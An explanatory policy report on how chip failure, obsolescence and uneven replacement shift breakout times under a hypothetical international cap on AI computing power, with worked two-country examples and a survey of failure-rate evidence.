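# How aging AI chips change the balance of an agreement that caps computing power

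## What a cap on AI chips limits, and what breakout time measures

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power used for artificial intelligence. Countries that feared a particular kind of AI system could sign one to keep each other from building it, roughly as the nuclear powers agreed to limit missiles. No such agreement is in force. Researchers have published several drafts, which rely heavily on controlling AI chips because inspectors can find and count them. But chips fail, newer ones outperform them within a few years, and only some countries can make replacements. A limit that suited every party when they signed it may suit some of them much less five years later.

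Suppose two countries sign such a cap. Country A holds chips with the combined speed of two million NVIDIA H100s, a widely used data-center processor from 2022. Country B holds half as much, and both governments accept two to one as a fair reflection of where they stand. Neither may hold more than it held at signature, though each may replace chips that fail. A has factories that make new AI chips, while B has always bought its chips abroad and its suppliers have stopped selling. If, for illustration, one chip in twenty fails for good each year, then after five years A has replaced every loss and still holds the equivalent of two million H100s, while B is down to about 774,000. The ratio has moved from 2 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1 without either country breaking a rule.

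How much this matters depends on how quickly each country could build the forbidden system if it left the agreement, and how soon the other would notice.

### Speed and total computation

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. The best-known accelerators are NVIDIA's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, a type of chip first developed for video games). Google makes its own, called the TPU.

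Engineers measure a chip's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. They measure the size of a training run, the long computation that turns data into a working model, in total operations (FLOP). The two relate as speed does to distance, but they are easy to mix up because their abbreviations are almost the same.

An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a short format common in training. Real training runs achieve well under that because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another; 40 percent of the maximum is a reasonable working figure. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40 percent of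 the maximum, that would take one H100 about 320 years, or ten thousand H100s about twelve days. A large model also does not fit in one chip's memory, and developers run many experiments before the final run, so a frontier project needs many thousands of chips wired together.

Fleets mix chips of different makes and ages, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing speed of one H100. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a limit of 5,000 trillion operations per second, which would let someone own five H100s or sixteen A100s, NVIDIA's previous generation, so an A100 is worth a little under a third of an H100-equivalent. The unit reflects peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory, electricity use and the speed of the links between chips, so two fleets with the same total can take quite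 different times to do the same job. It also doesn't adjust for age, and an old chip counts in full until it stops working.

### What a cap can apply to

A cap can apply to a training run, to the stock of chips a party holds, or to the number of chips it makes each year.

A cap on training runs limits the total computation in each run. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for instance, would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) models an agreement of the same type. Aging chips don't change the limit, since 10²⁴ operations is the same amount of work in any year, but they do affect how inspectors check it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors test the register, and the operator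 then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s at 40 percent utilization, but only about 235,000 on chips three times as fast. A party that has replaced its chips with the faster ones could therefore hide the same violation in a third of the unexplained hours, so inspectors would have to reduce the number they tolerate by the same proportion.

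A stock cap limits the computing power a party holds, which aging directly reduces. The cap sets no minimum, so a party whose chips are failing stays within the limit while its holdings shrink, as happened to B. If the cap counts chips rather than their speed, A also gains computing power, because each replacement is likely to be faster than the chip it replaces.

A production cap limits how many new chips a party makes in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in only two. Here the failure rate decides how large a fleet the permitted output can sustain. The stock stops growing when yearly losses equal yearly production, so its eventual size is

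production per year ÷ share of chips that fail per year.

An allowance of 100,000 chips a year supports a long-run stock of two million chips if 5 percent fail annually, and one million if 10 percent do. If negotiators misjudged the failure rate by a factor of two, they would misjudge the long-run stock by the same factor. A country with no chip factories gains nothing from the allowance, whatever the failure rate.

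A real agreement could combine these limits, but some are much easier to check than others. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verifiable controls are easier to put on chips than on data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. But they judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what a data center computes, though five years of serious effort might change that. Counting chips is simpler, and Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin at once if governments granted access. An agreement reached soon would therefore probably rely on counting chips, and aging shifts the balance most under that kind of limit.

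### Breakout time and detection time

Breakout time is the time from a party's decision to abandon the limits until it has the prohibited AI system. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it usually means the time a country would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration said that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lengthened that time from two or three months to at least a year, mainly by cutting the number of Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium.

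In the AI version of breakout time, accelerators take the place of centrifuges. Physics determines roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI system needs. That amount also falls over time with algorithmic progress, as better methods achieve the same capability with less computation. Estimates of AI breakout time therefore have a wide margin of error, and two governments looking at the same fleet of chips could reasonably reach different figures.

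Part of breakout time is preparation. A party can start training almost at once if its chips are in working data centers, but otherwise it has to build them first. Finke reports that the quickest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows twelve months. The rest of breakout time is mostly training time, which depends on the speed of the fleet.

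Detection time is the time from the start of a violation until the other parties know of it. If a government expels inspectors and announces its withdrawal, detection time is zero. It is harder to estimate for secret violations. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centers drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Ownership records are also incomplete. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them.

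Knowing is not yet acting. Governments need time to agree on what the evidence means and then to do something about it, whether that is sanctions, sabotage or restarting their own programs. An agreement protects its parties only if

detection time + response time < breakout time.

If the sum is larger, the other side learns of the violation, or acts on it, only after the forbidden system exists. The inequality slightly overstates how much time the defenders have, because breakout time can start before there is anything to detect. A party that has decided to leave can hire staff and draw up plans without violating the agreement, and those weeks count toward breakout time.

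Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through a version of this condition for two countries that agree to pause AI development, one of them six months behind the other. If the lagging country secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause, it catches up with the leader, which has stayed paused, after 12 months. But the model assumes that both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the same secret effort takes 8.6 months if it begins after one year and 5.7 months if it begins after two. An inspection system that guarantees detection within a year is just adequate at the start, provided the response is immediate. A year later it is too slow, because inspectors could detect a violation after ten months, within their standard, and the violator would already be ahead. Gan's numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real country, but the example shows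 that a margin that is safe when an agreement is signed can disappear even while everyone complies. A stock cap would limit the growth in computing power that drives this result, but it would not limit algorithmic progress or stop chips from being lost and replaced unevenly.

### Why each party watches the other's breakout time

The inequality shows only whether the defenders can act before the violator finishes. Governments will also want to know which party would finish first if both started building. They can compare the two using relative breakout time, which is one party's breakout time divided by the other's.

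Suppose the two countries from the opening each need six months to prepare. A's fleet then needs six months to train the forbidden system, while B's, with half the computing power, needs 12. Breakout takes A 12 months and B 18, so A's relative breakout time is 12 ÷ 18, or 0.67. Suppose also that each side takes three months to detect a violation and one month to respond.

If A breaks out, B has eight months left to apply pressure before A succeeds. If B responds by building the system itself, it finishes in month 22, ten months after A. If B breaks out and A responds by building the system too, A finishes in month 16, two months before B.

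Five years later B has lost 23 percent of its chips, and its training run takes 15.5 months instead of 12. Its breakout time is now 21.5 months, and A's relative breakout time has dropped to 0.56. The basic inequality still holds by at least as much as before, since B still has eight months to react to a breakout by A, and A has more time than before to react to one by B. But if A broke out and B raced to catch up, B would now finish 13.5 months after A instead of ten, while A, answering a breakout by B, would win by 5.5 months instead of two. An inspector who checked only whether detection was fast enough would miss this change in B's position.

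Differences in computing power can greatly affect such comparisons. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind in capability, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

### The state of diplomacy in December 2026

Recent talks between the United States and China about AI have produced no limit on computing power. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the technology, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. What would count as an incident remained unclear (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi Jinping called for keeping the technology under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects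 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

Calls for international rules are getting more specific about timing. At a summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed shared regional pools of GPUs so that more countries would have at least some computing power.

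Some analysts think limiting chips is the wrong approach. A July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US research group (NIPP (2026)), argues that counting and capping suits weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and the real contest is between industrial bases. The first point is partly right, since the chips that could train a forbidden system also do ordinary commercial work, and the parties to a cap would lose some of that work. The second is a good reason to consider who owns the factories as well as who holds the chips.

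The US government already uses the supply of new chips as leverage. In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. The best chip China can buy under license is NVIDIA's H200, which is second-tier by current standards. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind.

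## How AI chips lose value: failure, lost support and competition from newer chips

At the assumed failure rate of 5 percent a year, Country B would lose nearly a quarter of its chips in five years if it couldn't replace them. Modern AI chips probably fail permanently much less often than that, at least while their owner can get repairs. Owners retire most chips while they still work, because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them or because newer chips do the same job for less money and with less electricity. All of these matter to a company that rents out chips, but a government that keeps chips in case an agreement collapses cares mainly about whether they still run.

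### Physical failure

The most widely quoted failure rate for AI chips is 9 percent a year. It comes from Meta's training of Llama 3.1, a large language model from 2024, on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times. In the breakdown that the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood reproduces, faulty GPUs account for 148 of the stops, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside each processor accounts for 72. That makes 220 events, and scaling them up to a year gives

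(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.09.

The market research firm TrendForce relayed this as an annual failure rate of about 9 percent, or 27 percent over three years.

The arithmetic is right, but it counts interruptions to a job, and the GPU at fault may be working again minutes later. Thousands of GPUs train one model in step, so a fault in any of them can halt them all until engineers restart from a saved copy. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, separates failures after which training can resume on the same GPUs from those that first need a reset, a repair or a replacement. In 19 large jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. In another study, with 256 GPUs, it resolved 73 percent. The remaining failures include those where the GPU needed only a reset.

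A chip can survive some faults, such as memory errors. An H100 corrects a single flipped bit automatically. If two bits flip in the same word of memory, the chip can detect the error but not correct it, so it shuts down the affected program and, at the next reset, swaps the faulty row of memory for a spare. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), Cui, Ranjan and colleagues found that recovery features limited the damage from 92 percent of uncorrectable errors on the H100s in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. When a GPU runs out of spare rows, its owner has to consider replacing it.

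Better operations can also reduce the interruption rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds the usual eight GPUs, the Llama run had 3.8 by the same measure. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused just under a third of the interruptions in the newer job, so the calculation that gave 9 percent for Llama gives a little over 3 percent here. The engineers credit their fixes for specific faults and their quick isolation of malfunctioning GPUs. Some faults are harder to spot. Numerical problems caused 37 interruptions, and some of these came from chips that kept running but produced wrong answers, so a count of working chips would have included them.

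Replacement records are a better guide than error counts to attrition, the share of chips that permanently stop working each year. Delta's staff replaced four of its 448 A100s in 895 days because they failed to start up, and two of 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory faults. The H100 total comes from *DeltaAI Hardware and Network*, published by NCSA, the center that runs the machines. Dividing replacements by chip-years gives annual replacement rates of 0.36 percent for the A100s and 0.82 percent for the H100s, the same rates as in Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026), an analysis of how chips depreciate. Over roughly the same 895 days, the A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, about 3,700 for every chip replaced.

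Six replacements are too few for a precise rate. If failures occur at random, the A100 record is consistent with anything from about 0.1 to 0.9 percent a year, and the H100 record with 0.1 to 3 percent. Delta's chips were also used fairly lightly, with the A100s at about 51 percent utilization and the newly installed H100s at about 20 percent. A 146-day record is too short to show wear that begins after five years.

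Oak Ridge National Laboratory has a larger record, although it covers memory errors rather than replacements. In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024) examined the 27,756 V100s, the generation before the A100, in the lab's Summit supercomputer from January 2020 to May 2022. Of these, 112, or 0.4 percent, had a double-bit memory error. Thirty-three chips had such errors repeatedly, and Oak Ridge decommissioned 11 of those. Zeoli gives the same 0.4 percent for five and a half years of heavy use, but the logs cover about 2.4 years.

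The monthly number of double-bit errors on Summit held steady, so there was no sign that memory was wearing out across the fleet. But the chips with the heaviest lifetime use were somewhat more prone to errors, and few of Summit's chips were used heavily. Average power draw per chip clustered around 21, 49 and 76 watts, while a V100 can draw 300. Years of continuous AI training might well cause more errors.

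Claims of much shorter lives have weaker support. Tom's Hardware reported that data-center GPUs last one to three years, but the claim came from an unnamed Alphabet engineer whose identity the site could not verify. It also seems inconsistent with examples collected by the software engineer Sean Goedecke. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization, and the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS) said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips last, but customers who rent the chips would probably notice if a fleet failed within three years.

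IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI systems, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Many of those failures needed repair by the vendor. A company with a service contract gets most of that hardware back. A country that the vendor refuses to serve would have to make the repairs itself, and would permanently lose whatever it could not fix. It could therefore lose hardware at several times Delta's rate, even with the same chips.

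Oak Ridge's earlier supercomputer, Titan, had the worst failure record. The laboratory had replaced roughly 8,500 of Titan's 18,688 GPUs by early 2017, according to *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues). Most of the failures came from a resistor on the circuit board that corroded until the circuit broke. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) describes three rounds of rework during the machine's nearly seven-year life. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a 30 percent annual depreciation rate for computing power, based on Titan's failures.

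That figure overstates ordinary wear, since one bad component caused most of the failures and the GPUs installed in 2017 lasted much longer. But chips of the same model share their defects, so a country under a cap that depends on one model could still lose nearly half its chips within a few years, regardless of the average failure rate the negotiators assumed.

| Basis for the rate | What it counts | Rate per year | Chips left after five years if every event were a permanent loss |
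|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100s | Replacements | 0.36% | 98% |
| Delta, H100s | Replacements | 0.82% | 96% |
| Country B | Assumption | 5% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 training run | Job interruptions | 9% | 62% |
| Titan, as used in *GATE* | Failures, mostly from one defect | 30% | 17% |

This evidence best supports an attrition rate between 0.3 and 1 percent a year for a fleet whose owner can get parts and repairs. Five percent is plausible for an owner who can get neither, though no published record covers a modern fleet in that position.

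### Lost support, spare parts and servers

Cloud companies have so far retired GPUs after seven to nine years, even when the chips still worked. According to Zeoli, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud both dropped NVIDIA's K80 after about seven years. Azure retired the V100 in September 2025, after eight years, and Google Cloud closed its last machines with the P100, the V100's predecessor, on September 21, 2026, after nine years.

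NVIDIA's own support ends on a similar schedule. Programs use its GPUs through software called CUDA, and version 13.0, released in August 2025, no longer runs on the V100's generation. Older versions still work, so the change does not disable any chips. But V100 owners get no more improvements from NVIDIA, and their engineers have to adapt any new training software that requires CUDA 13.0 or later.

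Analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro, cited in Fortune (2025), pointed out that software released alongside new chips also speeds up older ones, such as the A100. A supported chip can therefore do more useful work at five years old than when it was new. A large state could probably write some of this software itself, but its engineers would then have less time to work on AI models.

Spare parts are harder to do without. Oak Ridge wanted to replace every GPU in Titan, but NVIDIA no longer made the part, so it replaced only the ones that NVIDIA's analysis identified as most likely to fail. Owners of newer chips will have a similar problem. Goedecke notes that NVIDIA made the A100 only from 2020 to 2024. Anyone who needs one now has to find it second-hand or take it from another machine.

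Parts are easier to reuse in some servers than in others. Summit's operators sometimes moved GPUs between servers, but in Delta's newer machines each H100 shares a module with an ordinary processor. Cui and colleagues think this tight packaging is one reason the H100s had far fewer connection faults than the A100s. However, a processor failure can also put a healthy GPU out of service.

The difference adds up in a frozen stock, where a party can add no new chips. Suppose a party has 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and 0.5 percent of the GPUs fail every year. After five years, about 200 of the 8,000 GPUs have failed, spread across about 180 servers. If the party can move GPUs between servers, it can gather the failed ones into 25 servers and run the other 975 at full strength. Otherwise, 18 percent of its servers are missing at least one working GPU and can't run jobs that need all eight.

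### Newer chips and falling prices

Obsolescence is the loss of value of a working chip because newer chips do more for the same money, power or space. The improvement in NVIDIA's chips gives an idea of its pace. The V100, from 2017, does 120 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to a presentation by Al Geist of Oak Ridge. The H100, from 2022, does 989 trillion, an increase of about 52 percent a year. Goedecke roughly estimates that the B100, from 2024, does five times the work of the A100, from four years earlier, an increase of about 50 percent a year.

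Energy efficiency improves more slowly than performance because each new chip draws more power. NVIDIA's *Introducing the World's Most Powerful Supercomputer* puts Summit's consumption at 13 megawatts for 27,648 V100s, or about 470 watts per GPU including its share of the server. An H100 needs around a kilowatt. It does roughly four times as much work as a V100 for the same energy, a gain of about 30 percent a year. Goedecke estimates that the B100 does five times the A100's work with twice the power, which comes to a gain of about 26 percent a year.

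The price of an operation has fallen at a similar pace. In 2020, AWS charged $4.10 an hour for an A100, or about $13 for the amount of computation an H100 can do in an hour. In September 2026, an H100 rented for $2.75 an hour. A dollar therefore bought about 4.7 times as much computation after six years, a gain of roughly 30 percent a year. The true gain may be a little smaller, because this compares a list price with a spot price, the rate for renting without a commitment.

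Rents for a particular chip usually fall as newer ones arrive, but not always. Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. In the series Zeoli compiled, its spot price had fallen to $4.77 a year later and to $3.60 at the start of 2025. One-year contracts, which are cheaper, reached their low of $1.70 in October 2025. They then rose 38 percent in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026, because cloud companies ran out of capacity, even though the H100's design was four years old and faster chips were on sale.

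The A100 has also kept more of its value than its age would suggest. It now rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. In August 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that lasts until 2029. An A100 costs more to rent per operation than an H100, because it is less than a third as fast. Customers are evidently paying for something besides peak speed, perhaps because small jobs can't use an H100's full capacity. A production cap could raise rental prices for older chips further, since it would slow the arrival of newer chips, which normally push those prices down.

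Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains why an owner might scrap a chip that still works. A data center has a limited supply of power, and newer chips earn more from each kilowatt. Once the gap is wide enough, the owner can make more money by using the old chip's power to run a new one. If the old chip's output also sells for less than its power and cooling cost, the chip is worth almost nothing. The A100 still earns at least two and a half times what it costs to run.

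The same facts are behind a dispute about company accounts. A company that buys a chip spreads the cost over an assumed useful life, so a longer assumed life raises reported profits in the early years. AWS was the first to lengthen its assumption, and by 2023 the three largest cloud companies had all settled on six years, according to SiliconANGLE. Critics think the true figure is closer to three. One of them, the investor Michael Burry, estimates that the big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

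Most of this concerns when chips earn their money. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, would earn about half of its six-year cash in the first two years. Rajgopal (2026) argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip can be economically obsolete while still running, and that old chips in use don't prove the accounting right. Equally, an accounting life of three years, even if it suits investors, doesn't mean that the chip stops working in the fourth. Negotiators who took two or three years as the lifetime of a country's fleet would badly underestimate what it could still do.

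### Market value and breakout value

A chip's market value is what someone would pay to own or rent it. Its breakout value is how much it would shorten the time its owner needs to build a forbidden AI system. An old chip does as many operations per second as when it was new, so its market value can fall far while its breakout value barely changes. The rent for an A100 has dropped by 61 to 75 percent since 2020, but the chip still does about 312 trillion operations per second.

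The two values differ because buyers and governments have different alternatives. Someone renting an A100 can compare it with an H100 and pay accordingly. A government that has just broken an agreement may be unable to buy chips at any price, so it will use whatever it has.

The Summit supercomputer shows how much an old fleet could do. At peak speed, its V100s equaled about 3,350 H100s. At 40 percent of that speed, they would take 35 days to complete the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1. At 20 percent, they would take 70 days. The 35-day run would use about 11 gigawatt-hours of electricity, costing around $1 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That expense would hardly matter to a government, though chips this inefficient would ruin a rental business.

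Even 20 percent may be optimistic for chips this old. Summit's V100s have 16 gigabytes of memory each, while the H100s that trained Llama 3.1 have 80. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, or adjustable number, in a model. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, so holding them and the values used to update them takes at least 81 H100s or 405 V100s. Summit had enough memory in total, but chips spend more time exchanging data when a model is divided among more of them.

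The links between chips make this worse. It takes 66 V100s to match the speed of one server with eight H100s. At six GPUs per server, as in Summit, those V100s would fill 11 servers, and data that would stay on the fastest links inside one H100 server would have to travel between them over a slower network. A job that uses more servers is also interrupted more often. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a job on 10,000 H100s would stop about three times a day. Matching its speed with V100s would take around 13,700 servers, and the job would stop about 32 times a day. Restarts can use up a lot of time. *ReviveMoE* mentions that Meta spent 56 percent of the training time for an earlier model, OPT-175B, dealing with failures.

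The cost of electricity is a minor concern in a breakout, but a limited supply may be a serious one. Thirteen megawatts can run either Summit's V100s or about 13,000 H100s, and the H100s are nearly four times as fast in total. A country's old chips therefore add to the effort only if it has electricity left after running its new ones. An old fleet is also harder to hide. V100s with the combined speed of 10,000 H100s would draw about 39 megawatts, well above the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably find a data center.

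Old chips also lack some number formats. An H100 runs the 8-bit format used in training at twice its 16-bit speed, but an A100 does not support that format. NCSA's *System Architecture* lists it for Delta's H200s, which are close relatives of the H100, but not for its A100s. For developers who can train in 8 bits, one H100 is worth about 6.3 A100s instead of 3.2. The V100 also lacks bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in large training runs. Its own 16-bit format covers a narrower range of values, so keeping training stable takes more care.

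These limits all existed when the chips were new. A V100 had 16 gigabytes of memory in 2017, which was enough for the models of the time. Its breakout value falls further only if the methods for building a forbidden system come to depend on features it lacks, such as larger memory or 8-bit arithmetic. Algorithmic progress can also raise that value, because a method that needs less memory or computation makes every surviving chip more useful.

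## How an aging stock changes breakout time

A government that keeps old chips in case an agreement collapses needs to know how their gradual loss changes its breakout time and its rival's. A short formula gives a rough answer:

breakout time = preparation time + required operations ÷ (utilization × speed of one H100 × number of H100-equivalents).

Required operations are all the arithmetic it takes to train the forbidden system, and utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The number of H100-equivalents changes from year to year:

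next year's stock = this year's stock − failed chips − retired chips + new chips.

Every term in the second equation is in H100-equivalents.

The following example is original to this report, and its countries are hypothetical. Suppose the forbidden system takes 10²⁸ operations, 2,500 times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Country A again holds the equivalent of two million H100s, but Country B now holds only half a million. Both run their chips at 40 percent of peak speed, and both have working data centers, so preparation takes no time.

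At 40 percent utilization, one H100 does about 1.03 × 10²¹ operations in a 30-day month, so the run takes about 9.75 million H100-months. A needs 9.75 ÷ 2, or 4.9 months, and B needs 9.75 ÷ 0.5, or 19.5 months. B's relative breakout time, meaning B's time divided by A's, is 4.

The ratio between the two breakout times is more reliable than the times themselves. If the system takes twice as many operations as assumed, both times double and the ratio is still 4.

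### Five years under three replacement rules

Suppose first that neither country can add chips and that 3 percent of each fleet fails every year. That rate is between the 1 percent or less that seems likely for owners who can get repairs and the 5 percent that is plausible for owners who can't. After five years, each country has 86 percent of its computing power left. A then needs 5.7 months to break out and B needs 22.7, the same ratio as before. Both sides have more time to notice a breakout and react, which makes the agreement slightly safer.

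An equal freeze still slightly favors A, whose lead over B has grown from 14.6 months to 17. The ratio stays at 4 only if both fleets fail at the same rate. If A can still get parts and loses 1 percent a year, while B cannot and loses 5 percent, the ratio rises to 4.9 even though neither country has installed new chips.

Now suppose A may replace its chips one for one and B has no supplier. Each year A replaces a fifth of its fleet, failed chips first and then the oldest, and each year's new chips are 40 percent faster than the last. After five years A still has two million chips. About 6 percent are originals, and the rest are split almost evenly among five newer vintages, which run from 1.4 to 5.4 times the speed of an H100. The average is about 3.0 times, so A holds the equivalent of six million H100s. A's breakout time is 1.6 months and B's is still 22.7, a ratio of about 14.

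This also breaks the condition that detection and response must together take less time than breakout. If detection takes three months and response takes one, as in the earlier example, then at the start of the agreement B could act just under a month before A finished. Five years later, B could not act until more than two months after A finished.

The result depends on how fast chips improve. NVIDIA's chips have become about 50 percent faster each year, which would put the ratio at 18. But faster chips also draw more power, and chips' energy efficiency improves by only about 30 percent a year. If A had no more electricity than it used when the agreement was signed, its fleet could improve only at that slower rate, and the ratio would be about 11.

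A stricter rule would let A restore only its original total speed. A would add 60,000 H100-equivalents a year to make up for failures. That would take about 43,000 new chips in the first year but only 11,000 in the fifth, because later chips are faster. A's breakout time would stay at 4.9 months, and the ratio would rise to 4.7 only because B's fleet is shrinking.

| Attrition per year | B's breakout time after five years | Ratio if both fleets are frozen | Ratio if A restores its original speed | Ratio if A replaces a fifth each year, one for one |
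|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.5 months | 4.0 | 4.2 | 13 |
| 3% | 22.7 months | 4.0 | 4.7 | 14 |
| 5% | 25.2 months | 4.0 | 5.2 | 15 |
| 10% | 33.0 months | 4.0 | 6.8 | 19 |

The replacement rule affects the ratio more than the failure rate does. One-for-one replacement more than triples the ratio even if only 1 percent of chips fail each year, while restoring the original speed raises it by about 70 percent if 10 percent fail. Negotiators would therefore gain more from agreeing on what A may install than from settling the exact failure rate.

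Preparation time lowers the ratios. If each country first needed six months to prepare, the ratio would start at 2.3 and rise to 3.8 under one-for-one replacement. But the gap between the two finishing dates would still grow from 14.6 months to about 21, and a government worried about losing a race would probably care more about that gap than about the ratio.

### Chips made after the breakout begins

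So far each country has used only the chips it had on the day it broke out. A country with a factory could keep adding to them while the training run was under way. If it adds the same number every month, the run ends when

starting stock × months + ½ × monthly output × months² = 9.75 million H100-months.

The factor of one half is there because a chip that arrives partway through the run works for only part of it.

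A factory making 100,000 H100-equivalents a month would reduce A's initial breakout time only from 4.9 months to 4.4. The same factory in B would reduce B's from 19.5 months to 9.8. In those 9.8 months, B would make 980,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice its initial fleet, whereas A's factory would add less than a quarter to A's fleet before A finished.

A factory therefore matters most to a country with few chips. A country with this factory and no chips would finish in 14 months, sooner than B could with half a million H100s and no factory. The factory would also greatly reduce the delay caused by B's aging chips. After five years of 3 percent attrition, B would need 10.3 months with the factory, only two weeks more than at signature. Without it, the same losses would add more than three months.

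These figures assume that new chips start work as soon as they leave the factory. In practice someone has to package, ship and install them, and the factory may first have to switch from other products. If the first new chips arrived six months after the breakout began, B would need 13.7 months. A would finish before then, without any help from its factory.

Scher and colleagues considered whether letting countries keep their chips makes breakout too quick. They estimate that if countries gave up both existing chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft agreement still leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI systems, and it relies on inspection and enforcement to prevent violations. That trade is reasonable as long as a dangerous system still requires a lot of computation.

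### Algorithmic progress works faster than attrition

Algorithmic progress keeps reducing the number of operations that training requires. Scher and colleagues estimate that this number has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that pace, Scher and Thiergart point out, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later.

In the worked example, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency outweighs the loss of chips. If both fleets are frozen and 3 percent of the chips fail each year, B's breakout time falls from 19.5 months to 6.7 months after one year and 2.3 months after two. After five years, B has lost 14 percent of its computing power, but the run needs only 1/243 of the original operations, and the formula gives a breakout time of less than three days. Two-thirds of B's chips would have to fail every year to keep its breakout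 time constant.

A frozen stock therefore becomes more dangerous as it ages. If both countries learn the new methods, the fourfold advantage remains, but the two times fall to 17 hours and three days. Preparation would then take up nearly all of the time before either country had the system.

Freezing chips would still slow AI down a great deal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Multiplied by a threefold yearly gain from better methods, that makes effective computation grow fifteenfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about two and a half years. With better methods alone, it would take a little over six.

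### How fast methods are improving

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year, partly because researchers measured different things.

The lowest estimate comes from small controlled experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). For successive years between 2019 and 2025, Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on fairly easy questions. The computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, better text accounted for a 12-fold gain and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. Patel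 and Han think their runs were too small to show some of the improvements that matter in large runs.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found strong evidence that large training runs gain more from algorithmic progress than small ones. They removed improvements from a modern model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. In small runs, all the improvements from 2012 to 2023 together gave a gain of less than 100-fold. But the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over an older design called the LSTM grew with the size of the run. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the trend level for notable models in 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Most of it came from the transformer and from a better balance between the size of a model and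 the amount of text it learns from. The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, so the total is much less certain than the finding that large runs gain more.

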